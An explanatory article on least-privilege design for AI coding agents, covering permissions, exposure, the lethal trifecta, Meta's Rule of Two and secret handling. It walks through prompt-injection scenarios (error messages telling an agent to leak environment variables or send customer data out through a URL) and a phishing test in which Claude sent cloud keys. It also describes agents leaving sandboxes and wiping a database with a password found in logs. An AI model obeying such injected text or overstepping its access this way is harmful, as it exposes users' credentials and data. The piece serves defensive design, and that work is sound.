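# Least-privilege access for AI coding agents on GitHub, cloud and container platforms, and how to judge what exposure is acceptable

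## What a coding agent is given and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands and tool calls to do software work, such as looking for a bug, editing the code, running the tests and sending the change to a colleague for review. To do this, it needs files to read, a machine on which to run commands and, usually, a few credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act under a given identity. Least-privilege access means giving the agent only the access its task needs.

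Least privilege predates coding agents by half a century. Computer scientists developed it for programs and human users, and most organisations have applied it loosely because applying it strictly to people takes a lot of work. Applying it loosely is riskier with coding agents, partly because of how they run.

### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a person by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the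 program carries it out, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns an answer, and one message from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's documentation page *Agent loop* describes the same cycle for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

The model only produces text. The program around it, which Bolin calls the harness, carries out the model's requests using whatever files, network connections and credentials the harness has. A permission is an allowed operation on a named resource, such as reading one folder. An agent's permissions are therefore the harness's permissions, however well the developer has trained the model. The results of tool calls also come back as text. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a request to read a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers, and the file's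 contents become part of the model's next input.

What an agent can reach depends largely on where its harness runs. On a laptop, the harness starts under the developer's login, so it can reach saved keys and open sessions unless something blocks them. Claude Code works this way, with access to the user's files, command line and network. A team can also start an agent on a build server, a shared machine that compiles and tests code automatically. Nobody is watching there, and the machine often holds the credentials that the build uses. An agent can also run in the vendor's cloud, on a temporary machine with a copy of the code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company runs the code its chat product writes in temporary server-side environments, which keeps the user's files out of reach but also limits what the model can do.

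### From a repository to a running service

An online shop might use one program, the invoicing service, to issue all its invoices. The shop stores the program's source code on GitHub, a site that hosts code, in a repository, which is a folder of files with the history of every change to them. A developer makes changes on a branch, a separate version of the code, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. Colleagues can read the changes, comment on them and approve them on the pull request's page. The new code also triggers the build pipeline, a series of automatic steps that turn the source code into a working program and test it. If any step fails, the build fails and the pipeline produces a log of error messages.

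A successful build often produces a container, which packages the program with the libraries it needs and runs it in isolation from other programs on the same machine. Busy teams run many containers across a cluster, a group of machines managed by one system, commonly Kubernetes. Kubernetes handles containers in small units called pods, and restarting a pod is often the quickest way to fix a program that has hung. The team rents the machines through a cloud account with a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The same account usually holds the team's databases, stored files and logs, along with the rules on who can access them. Many teams also run two copies of the whole system, a staging copy where they try changes first and a production copy that serves customers.

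Suppose the shop now uses a coding agent to repair failing builds of the invoicing service. The agent opens pull requests with its repairs, reads the staging logs and restarts staging pods. People merge the pull requests, and the agent's job doesn't involve production. Even this narrow job involves a fair number of resources.

| Resource | What the agent does there | What lets it in |
|---|---|---|
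| The machine it runs on | Edits a copy of the code, runs the tests | The login under which the harness starts |
| The service's repository | Reads code, uploads a branch, opens pull requests | A GitHub token |
| The build pipeline | Reads the logs of failed builds; its uploads start new ones | The same token |
| Package registries, the public sites from which builds download other people's code | Downloads libraries | An open internet connection |
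| The cloud account | Reads staging logs | A cloud credential |
| The staging cluster | Lists and restarts pods | A cluster credential |
| The model's provider | Sends the text of each step, receives the reply | The provider's own key |

Unless an organization runs the model on its own machines, the agent sends any source file or log line it opens to the model provider, an outside company, as part of the model's next input.

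### Least privilege, and the settlement on roles

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). The main benefit they named was limiting the damage from an accident or error. They added that having fewer privileged programs means fewer unforeseen interactions between them, and fewer programs to inspect when somebody suspects misuse.

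They also argued that access should rest on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. Mistakes are then easier to notice. Suppose the shop lists the repositories its agent may change and accidentally leaves one out. The agent fails when it tries to change that repository, and somebody notices the same afternoon. If the shop instead lists the repositories the agent may *not* change and leaves one out, nothing fails, and the gap can stay open for years.

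Much hangs on what counts as "the job". Saltzer and Schroeder wrote of completing it, which suggests a task with an end. Organisations have mostly settled for the other sense of the word, the post that somebody holds. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave this arrangement its standard form. Permissions belong to roles, such as developer or auditor, and people become members of roles. When a person changes teams, an administrator changes one membership instead of scores of separate permissions. Roles also last, since the work an organisation does changes more slowly than its staff. In their base model, what a person can do in a working session *s* is

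permissions(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some role *r* active in *s* }

where *PA* is the record of which permission *p* belongs to which role *r*. The task appears nowhere in the formula. An administrator can make a role as narrow as the work of its members allows, but, as Sandhu and colleagues conceded, nothing in the model forces anyone to do so.

It is reasonable to give people more access than each task requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that changing a person's access for every task would take up other people's time and coordination. People also use some judgement about the permissions they don't need. A developer who can open forty repositories may need three of them in a week, and generally knows which three.

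An agent fits this arrangement badly. It reaches its resources through access controls that engineers built for people and services, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes, and companies typically fix its permissions once, at set-up. Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the resulting permissions as covering whatever the role might ever need. At nine, for example, the invoicing agent needs the repository to correct a misspelt file name. At ten, a developer asks why staging returns errors, and the agent needs only the logs. At eleven, it needs the cluster credential to restart a pod. A role that covers all three tasks gives the agent access to that credential at nine, while it is reading error messages that strangers wrote.

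Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions are hard to set because no fixed program defines its task. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, and an outsider can check the list against the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, which may change at any moment. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service like GitHub, where an issue is a page for discussing one problem. The right permissions would let the agent open that page and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent now needs to read but not write. It may already have taken in unvetted text from the page, and any method of working out the new permissions from its context has to account for that text.

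The role-based model allows some flexibility, because a member of a powerful role can leave it inactive until a task requires it. But Sandhu and colleagues left activation to the user's discretion and assumed the user was human. They mentioned autonomous agents as a possible extension but excluded them for simplicity. An agent's discretion offers little protection when it may be acting on someone else's instructions, so Noyan wants the decision made outside the agent.

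He also tried to measure what is lost by settling for permissions based on roles, using 100 synthetic office tasks. The baseline was an agent that held all fifteen permissions in the test, with riskier permissions weighted more heavily. Limits per department removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted total, and also computing permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent. The direction of the result is believable, but its size deserves less trust because every request in the test was harmless and the measure counts removing a permission as a gain even when the task needed it, which happened in 23 per cent of the tasks.

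### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by whether the harm begins with the user, the model or an outside attacker. The invoicing agent could face all three kinds of risk in an ordinary week.

Users can misuse an agent maliciously, but careless misuse will be more familiar. Suppose a developer is late with a release, and the build fails on a test which checks that one customer cannot open another's invoices. The developer tells the agent to get rid of the test. The agent deletes it, the build passes, and a hurried colleague approves the pull request, titled "Fix failing build".

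Model misbehaviour is harm that an agent causes without anyone asking for it. Suppose the tests fail because the staging database contains old records. While reading the staging logs, the agent finds the database password, which a program has printed there. It connects, empties the table, deleting a month of another team's test data, and reruns the tests, which pass. In Anthropic's experience, better models misread situations less often but are also better at finding routes to a goal that no one thought to forbid, so they do not simply remove this risk. The company has seen its own models leave a sandbox, an environment where controls outside the model limit what a program can reach, to finish a task.

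Outside attack covers conventional break-ins to the software around the model and also prompt injection, which is specific to systems of this kind. In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Because the agent works in a loop, the text of a web page, a README or an error message enters the model's input alongside the user's request, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat it only as information. For example, an attacker could take over a small public library that the invoicing service depends on and publish a version that fails with a long error message. In that message, the attacker could ask anyone repairing the build to list the machine's environment variables (settings that often include credentials) in the pull request, supposedly to help with diagnosis. The agent has to read the message to do its job. If it follows the instruction, everyone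 with access to the repository can read the credentials.

A rule against following instructions found in files would not solve this. Error messages often contain good advice, and a build-repairing agent that ignored all of it would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the GitLab agent, which may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and sensibly summarise both. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A web browser can apply a similar test because it records which site supplied each script, but agents have no comparably reliable record of where an instruction originated. Checking the tool does not help much either. Anthropic notes that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a README that contains malicious instructions.

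The instructions can even arrive through the user, who pastes in a prompt from what looks like a colleague's email. When Anthropic's own testers tried this on an employee, Claude sent off the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes cannot detect this, because the request came from the user.

Training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 5 or 6 per cent when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. An agent that reads build logs all day gives attackers many chances to try. Anthropic therefore separates the likelihood of a failure from its blast radius, the most damage that one failure could do. It argues that safeguards and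 training have reduced the likelihood, but that the blast radius keeps growing as agents get wider access.

Permissions mainly limit how much damage a failure can do, and they help more in some cases than in others. A credential that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whatever the cause, so the false error message would have exposed nothing of value on a machine without secrets. Narrower access would not have saved the deleted test, because the agent's job is to edit the service's code, and only an attentive reviewer could have caught the deletion. The agent was able to empty the table even though nobody had given it any permission on the database, because it had permission to read logs and one of them contained a password.

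## Exposure: what an agent can reach, as against what it was granted

The invoicing agent emptied a database table, even though a list of its permissions would have shown "read staging logs" and no database. The shop needed to consider the agent's exposure, which is broader than its permissions and covers what an agent could read, change, destroy or send out if it misused a resource it can reach.

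Someone decides which permissions to grant an agent, but exposure also depends on what the resource contains. Permission to read logs exposes little while programs print only error codes, but a great deal once one of them prints a password. Printing the password is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit or an accident can trigger. Exposure doesn't require a flaw, though. If the agent's token allows it to delete the repository, deletion is part of the exposure even when the token, GitHub and the harness all work as designed. Risk combines how bad the damage would be with how likely it is.

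Leaving likelihood out makes exposure easier to establish. A team can find out what a token allows by reading its settings and trying it, whereas the chance that a model follows a hidden instruction depends on the model, the attacker and the number of attempts. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to assume that an injection lets an attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Taking the password out of the logs lowers both exposure and risk, whereas using a better-trained model lowers only the risk.

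### Effective authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* defines an agent's effective authority at a given moment as the set of operation-and-resource pairs, such as writing to the invoicing repository, that the agent can cause the surrounding systems to carry out. This includes what it can do directly and what it can do through any credential or tool server (a separate program that offers tools to the agent and carries out the calls) within its reach. Whoever issues the permissions can count only what they issued, and the paper treats a sound count of the rest as an open research question.

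A team can still get a useful approximation by working outwards from what it knows:

E₀ = the pairs that the agent's own logins and tokens allow

Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ, plus the pairs allowed by any credential that Eₙ lets the agent read, plus the pairs that any other program will carry out on what Eₙ lets the agent write or request

The team repeats the second step until a round adds nothing new. For the invoicing agent, the first round adds a lot. Suppose the harness runs on the laptop of a developer who signed in to the production cluster last week and never signed out. The command that restarts a staging pod can then restart a production pod too. Her home folder also holds a settings file with a token for another team's repository. The agent reads staging logs through a tool server installed for the shop's on-call engineers, and that server has its own credential for the production logs as well.

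The agent's access through the build pipeline is harder to spot because the agent has no login there. The pipeline runs the tests in whatever branch the agent uploads, and it holds a key for publishing finished containers. If the pipeline makes that key available to the tests, the agent can publish a container by writing a test that uses it, even though the agent was never given the key.

The grants themselves are often wider than the team realises. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* gives the example of a coding assistant that uses GitHub's own tool server with an older type of token, which covers every repository the user can open. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, though summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. An agent may also use the access it doesn't need. The paper cites a test of 11 models across 544 scenarios, in which six of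 the models chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

### The confused deputy

The developer's open session and the log server's credential are both examples of ambient authority. This is access a program has only because of the login it runs under or the machine it runs on. The program doesn't have to specify which permission it is using, or for whom.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that ran with both its own permissions and those of the user who invoked it. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named BILL. The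 operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, and it had no way to specify which to use for each file. Hardy found no faulty line in its code, which was correct when written and became unsafe when the engineers added the licence. To notice this, they would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

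Tymshare first gave the compiler a way to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who wasn't allowed to write to BILL would have no capability to give for writing to it.

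The shop's log server could fail in the same way. An error message might contain an instruction to compare the failure with yesterday's production logs. The invoicing agent would request those logs, and the server would fetch them with its own valid credential. Following Hardy, the shop could have the harness attach to each request a token that covers only the invoicing service's staging logs, and have the server use that token instead of its own credential. The request for production logs would then fail, whatever had prompted it.

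The model itself is harder to fix. A programmer can attach the right authority to each of a compiler's tasks, because separate code handles statistics and debugging output, whereas a model receives its user's request and a stranger's error message as one text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks designers can only reduce the damage. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents that run on users' own machines and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in the model's input. The paper left out coding agents, arguing that they run in more tightly controlled environments. That is accurate for an agent in a vendor's cloud, but less accurate for one running under a developer's login.

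A valid credential is therefore not enough for access control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. It calls for a check at every tool call of who delegated the authority and where the content behind the call came from. Both parts of the check matter for the staging logs, which the agent has permission to read and which may contain text that no colleague wrote.

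David C passes on a simpler rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied literally, this rule would stop the invoicing agent from doing its job, because the stranger who wrote the error message has no right to upload a branch to the shop's repository. The shop can still apply the rule in part by keeping the production logs, the cluster and the developer's other tokens out of the agent's reach while it reads such messages.

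### Four questions about a resource

A team can examine exposure more easily by asking, for each resource, what the agent could read, change, destroy or send out. The answers for three of the invoicing agent's resources might look like this.

| The agent could | Invoicing repository | Staging logs | Staging cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Source code, and any secret that someone once saved with it | Error messages, and any password or customer record that a program prints | Settings of the running programs, sometimes including passwords |
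| Change | Branches and pull requests, and so what the pipeline runs | Nothing | Which pods are running |
| Destroy | Colleagues' unmerged branches | Nothing | Work that a pod holds only in memory |
| Send out | Anything the agent has read, to everyone who can open the pull request | Nothing through the logs themselves | Nothing, if the agent can only list and restart pods |

Two further properties affect how much an answer matters. The first is reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo the damage and how hard that is. A restarted pod is running again within moments, and a deleted branch can be restored if a colleague still has a copy. The shop can change a leaked password, but it can't take back a customer list that an outsider has seen. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes short, metered grants of access for agents, but says that these limit exposure rather than harm, since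 a disclosure can take seconds. It would therefore forbid any access whose misuse nobody can undo, or require a person to approve each use.

Detectability is whether anyone would notice. Reading leaves the data unchanged, so only an access log can reveal it. By contrast, the repository's history permanently records the deletion of the test from the previous section, but somebody still has to look. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures can reveal the attempt.

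The two properties are separate but affect each other. If the shop keeps database backups for 30 days, it can easily restore an emptied table, but the loss becomes permanent if nobody notices it within that time.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

The last row of the table is the only one you can't complete by looking at a single resource. An agent can't send data out through the logs themselves, for example, but it can copy a log line into a pull request or send it over an internet connection.

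Suppose the shop has given the invoicing agent three permissions on three different days: to read the logs of failed builds, to read the staging logs, and to download libraries from the internet. Staging runs on a copy of last month's customer records, so its logs contain names and amounts. A cautious colleague would probably approve each permission, since all three only involve reading.

An attacker then publishes a broken version of a library that the service uses. In its error message, the attacker writes that a compatible version is available at a web address, and that the agent should add the latest invoice errors from staging to the end of the address so that the site can pick the right file. The agent looks up the errors, adds them to the address and requests it. The attacker's server records the request, including the customer names. A download request can send data out in this way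 because the requester chooses the address.

Removing any one of the three would have stopped this attack. If the build logs had contained no text from outsiders, the agent would never have received the instruction. Without the staging logs, it would have had no customer data to take. If it had been able to download only from a few approved registries, it could not have contacted the attacker's server, although attackers sometimes send data out through approved sites too.

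The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, gave this combination its usual name, the lethal trifecta. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists its parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. His example is GitHub's tool server, a single product that could read public issues, which anyone can file, read the user's private repositories, and open pull requests that outsiders could see. He notes that vendors usually fix such holes in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they can't protect users who combine tools from several suppliers.

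A review that ranks permissions by the power of the operation would rate the invoicing agent's three permissions as low as possible. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* suggests such a ranking, with reading at 1, writing at 3 and administration at 9, but adds a separate check because the ranking ignores confidentiality. The check counts how many of three properties a working session has acquired: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that leads outside or changes something. The price of extra access is multiplied by

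1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the three that the session has acquired. One property gives a factor of 1.5 and two give 3. With all three the factor would be infinite, and the system refuses the request outright. In the paper's simulation, a hijacked agent obtained access to eight private repositories in turn but could never open the public pull request it needed to publish them. The authors chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation shows how the scheme would behave and is no evidence of how often it would succeed. Few deployed systems seem to have anything comparable. Surapani and colleagues, reviewing 89 sources, name limits on combined access as one of the two main gaps in the field.

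### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering anything that lasts, such as a file or a running service. Meta adapted the rule partly from Willison and partly from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*. Under the Chromium rule, the browser's security team generally rejects code that combines untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

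Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, says the trifecta's one problem is that it covers only data theft. He welcomes Meta's addition of changing state, which also covers an injected instruction to delete a database. Meta also broadens the private data category to include sensitive systems, and allows an agent to have all three properties if a person or another reliable check approves its actions. It does not give this role to filters that try to spot malicious text. This is sensible given an October 2025 study that Willison reports, in which researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attempts as they went, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

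The invoicing agent has all three properties. It reads error messages that outsiders wrote (A), has access to the source code and staging logs (B), and uploads branches and restarts pods (C). Meta's example of a coding agent drops A by accepting only material written by people the organisation trusts. That suits an agent that works on internal code, but an agent that repairs builds has to read the output of third-party libraries. Dropping B is no easier, because the agent needs the source code, which Meta's diagram counts as sensitive. That leaves restricting C. The shop could block internet access except to chosen registries, show pull requests only to colleagues, and have a person approve each upload before the pipeline runs it.

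Even an agent that follows the rule can do serious damage. The invoicing agent had read only logs from the shop's own programs when it emptied the staging table, so it lacked property A. It had just two of the three properties, which the rule allows, but the other team still lost a month of test data.

Willison has a related objection to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to systems that don't matter, such as a closed test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on a prior judgement about which systems matter. Before the accident,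 the shop would probably have judged that staging didn't matter.

Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The objection is therefore a reason not to use the rule as a general test of safety, though its short form can suggest that use. The objection does not weaken the rule's claim about prompt injection. The shop also needs the four questions. Asking what the agent could destroy would have led it to the staging database, and to measures that work with or without an attacker: keeping the password out of the logs, giving the service a database login that cannot delete whole tables, and backing up the database every night.

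## Secrets and API keys

The invoicing agent emptied the staging table using a password nobody had given it. The database accepted the password because a password works for whoever presents it. So does an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service to identify the caller. Developers call passwords, API keys and similar values secrets. A coding agent can usually reach several secrets, and its exposure depends heavily on whether it can read them or only use them.

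### Reading a key and using a key

An agent that can read a key can copy it into a pull request, a log or a web address. Whoever receives the copy can use it from any computer until the key expires or somebody revokes it. If another program holds the key and adds it to the agent's requests, the agent has no key to copy. An attacker who hijacks the agent can still do damage with the key, but only through that program and only until somebody stops the agent.

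Copied keys often keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64 per cent still worked, according to its account in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). Large companies may also leave stolen keys active. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) cites two outside firms that believe an attacker used keys from Microsoft's build pipelines to publish malicious packages in May 2026. Microsoft apparently never replaced the keys, and weeks later the attacker seems to have used them again to plant malware in 73 Microsoft repositories. In its quoted statement, Microsoft mentions an investigation but not the keys.

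A single instruction in a prompt can be enough to make an agent copy a key. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt that read mostly like routine set-up instructions. One step asked Claude to open the file where Amazon's command-line tool keeps its login keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

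All 25 runs used that one prompt, so the result measures how reliably Claude followed a well-disguised request from its own user. It doesn't measure the success rate of phishing in general or of instructions hidden in files. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and concludes that only limits outside the model would have worked, such as keeping the key file out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing request.

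An attacker may need only minutes to exploit a leaked key. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft described an attacker's AI agent that searched public GitHub repositories and found a client secret, the password an application uses to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. The agent signed in as that application and, five minutes after starting its search, was taking data from an Azure Key Vault, a service where companies store other secrets. According to GitGuardian, some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, and the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds.

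Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this was one observed case, not an average. Accounts differ on which tool the attacker used. GitGuardian names ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to run security tests, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic software in general. Either way, a weekly review of leaked keys would have come too late.

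### Where the keys are

A team has to find its keys before it can keep them away from an agent. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that commonly hold credentials and warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose them. The rough list below combines those files with the places that security firms have searched.

| Place | What it may hold | Why the agent can read it |
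|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys that programs need while they run | Commands normally inherit them from the harness |
| `.env` files in the project | API keys, database passwords | They sit beside the code |
| Login files of command-line tools | Cloud, GitHub, container and cluster credentials | They sit in the home folder of the user whose login the agent runs under |
| Settings of tool servers | Keys for the services behind the tools | The harness often reads them to start the tools |
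| The agent's saved permissions and transcripts | Any key that appeared in a command | The harness wrote them |
| Git history | Keys that someone deleted from the current files | A copy of a repository normally includes its history |

Git, the program that records a repository's history, keeps old versions of every file, so a key saved by mistake stays in the history even if the developer deletes it a minute later. To test how easily an agent finds such keys, GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, some in old versions and some on side branches. It ran the agent ARTEX without a dedicated secret scanner, and in some runs asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials, including a key that the next change had removed. The model then declined to use the keys, so the test covers only discovery.

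Attackers have also used victims' own coding agents to find secrets. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) describes malware from August 2025 that looked for Claude Code and two similar agents on infected machines, then had them search for secrets with their permission checks loosened. The malware leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims.

#### Keys in tool settings

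Tool servers are another place to look for secrets. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and need a key for each service they reach. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, warns that such software often keeps long-term keys in unencrypted files, which backup programs may copy to the cloud and other users of a shared machine may be able to open.

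Hush Security, which sells identity security products, studied about 82,000 tool configuration files from public GitHub repositories in September 2026. It searched for the file names that the main coding agents use, then examined each slot where a credential belongs. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that 12 per cent of the slots contained an actual credential instead of a safer reference to one stored elsewhere. Hush also checked up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 files with credentials, and in 243 of them found a secret that was no longer in the current version.

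Hush did not test any of the credentials, and some may no longer work. It identified them by known formats or, failing that, by features such as length and randomness. It calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's search leaves out forks and side branches and limits the number of results. A lower bound is reasonable for the number of exposed credentials, but the 12 per cent figure could be too high or too low because the files it found may not be typical.

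#### Keys in the agent's own settings

The harness can also create new copies of a key. Claude Code normally prompts the user to approve most commands before it runs them. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the permission in a settings file in the project folder. When it saves the exact command, the file will also contain any key or password in that command.

Claude Code sets git to ignore its "Don't ask again" file, but only in the developer's personal git settings. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this protection applies only on the machine where it was set up. If the project folder moves to another machine, git may upload the file with everything else.

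Apiiro, which sells application security products, searched public GitHub repositories for the file in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies. Of these, 1,122 (about 1 per cent) held at least one secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. They contained 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud. Apiiro did not test the secrets, but one organisation confirmed that its key had worked.

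GitGuardian counted differently, including everything developers had uploaded since January 2025, even if they had since deleted it. It found 31,088 credentials in copies of the file. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that 5,343 of them, about one in six, worked when GitGuardian detected them.

The evidence is against Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who replied to Apiiro that people must have created and uploaded the exposed files by hand because Claude Code excludes the ones it creates. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 of the exposures and found that every secret was in a rule with the exact form that the approval prompt writes. Apiiro found that a change with Claude as co-author had modified the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

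Cherny also recommended secret scanning, which would help only partly. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that scanners look for the recognisable formats of API keys, while a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word.

#### How much of this is due to AI

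The best-known count of leaked secrets, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, found 28.65 million new secrets in public changes on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before, and linked the rise to AI-assisted coding. But public changes grew by 43 per cent, according to the company's press release (GitGuardian, 2026), so the number of secrets per change fell by about 6 per cent. The larger total therefore reflects more code being written rather than more carelessness per change.

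GitGuardian also found that changes co-authored by AI assistants were twice as likely to leak secrets, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. That comparison alone doesn't show that the assistants caused the difference, because the people who use them may be less experienced or work on different projects. The mechanism Apiiro described is better evidence that agents add to the problem, because the firm reproduced it with current models and traced it to the harness.

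### Removing, masking and expiring keys

The surest remedy is to remove the key from the agent's environment. Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files that the task needs, which leaves out the login files and the `.env` file. The invoicing agent needs a database to run its tests, but the shop can create an empty one for each run, with a password that works only for that database. The staging password can then stay within the staging service, provided the service stops printing it in its logs.

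The team has to revoke a leaked key, because deleting it from the file doesn't stop it from working. Revoking it can break any program that still depends on it, so GitGuardian advises finding those programs first. It also advises checking the access logs for new keys, accounts or roles after replacing the key, because an attacker who created one while the old key worked can keep using it after the team revokes the original.

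Masking leaves the key in place but hides it from view. For example, a build system may replace known secrets with asterisks in its logs, or a harness may strip keys from the environment variables that its commands receive. Masking covers only the routes that an engineer thought of. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a version of Claude Code for build pipelines that could hide keys from shell commands but not from a separate file-reading tool. Anthropic has since blocked that route. A log filter that searches for a key's exact text will also miss an encoded copy, and the phishing prompt at Anthropic told Claude to encode the file before sending it. Masking helps prevent accidental disclosure, but a determined attacker will look for a way round it.

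A short lifetime accepts that a key may leak and limits how long the copy is useful. The time available to an attacker is

*W* = min(*t*<sub>expiry</sub>, *t*<sub>revocation</sub>) − *t*<sub>copy</sub>

where the three times are when the key expires, when someone revokes it and when the attacker copies it. If the key never expires, *W* depends entirely on somebody noticing the leak. If it lasts an hour and the attacker copies it after 40 minutes, *W* is at most 20 minutes.

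Short expiry helps a lot with keys in old files. An hour-long token from 2022 would have been useless to anyone who found it in 2026. It helps much less if an attacker's program is scanning for new leaks, since 20 minutes is four times as long as the agent in Microsoft's case needed. It also doesn't stop a hijacked agent that is still running, because the agent's harness will normally fetch a new token when the old one expires.

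Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine and keeps the user's own credentials outside it, in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a token that lasts for one session and has a narrower scope than the user's login. Anthropic can revoke this token without signing the user out.

### The credential proxy

A session token can still leak while it is valid. A credential proxy avoids this by keeping the credential outside the sandbox altogether and adding it to the agent's requests on the way out. Anthropic recommends this arrangement, which works as follows:

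1. The agent sends a request without a credential.
2. The proxy checks that the destination is on its list of permitted services.
3. The proxy adds the credential and forwards the request.
4. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply to the agent and records the exchange.

Adding the credential is difficult because most online services use HTTPS, which encrypts a request all the way from the sender to the service. The credential normally goes in a header, a line at the top of the request, which is encrypted too. An ordinary proxy can see which service the agent is contacting, but it can't read the request or add anything to it. The shop therefore has to build a custom tool or let the proxy decrypt the traffic.

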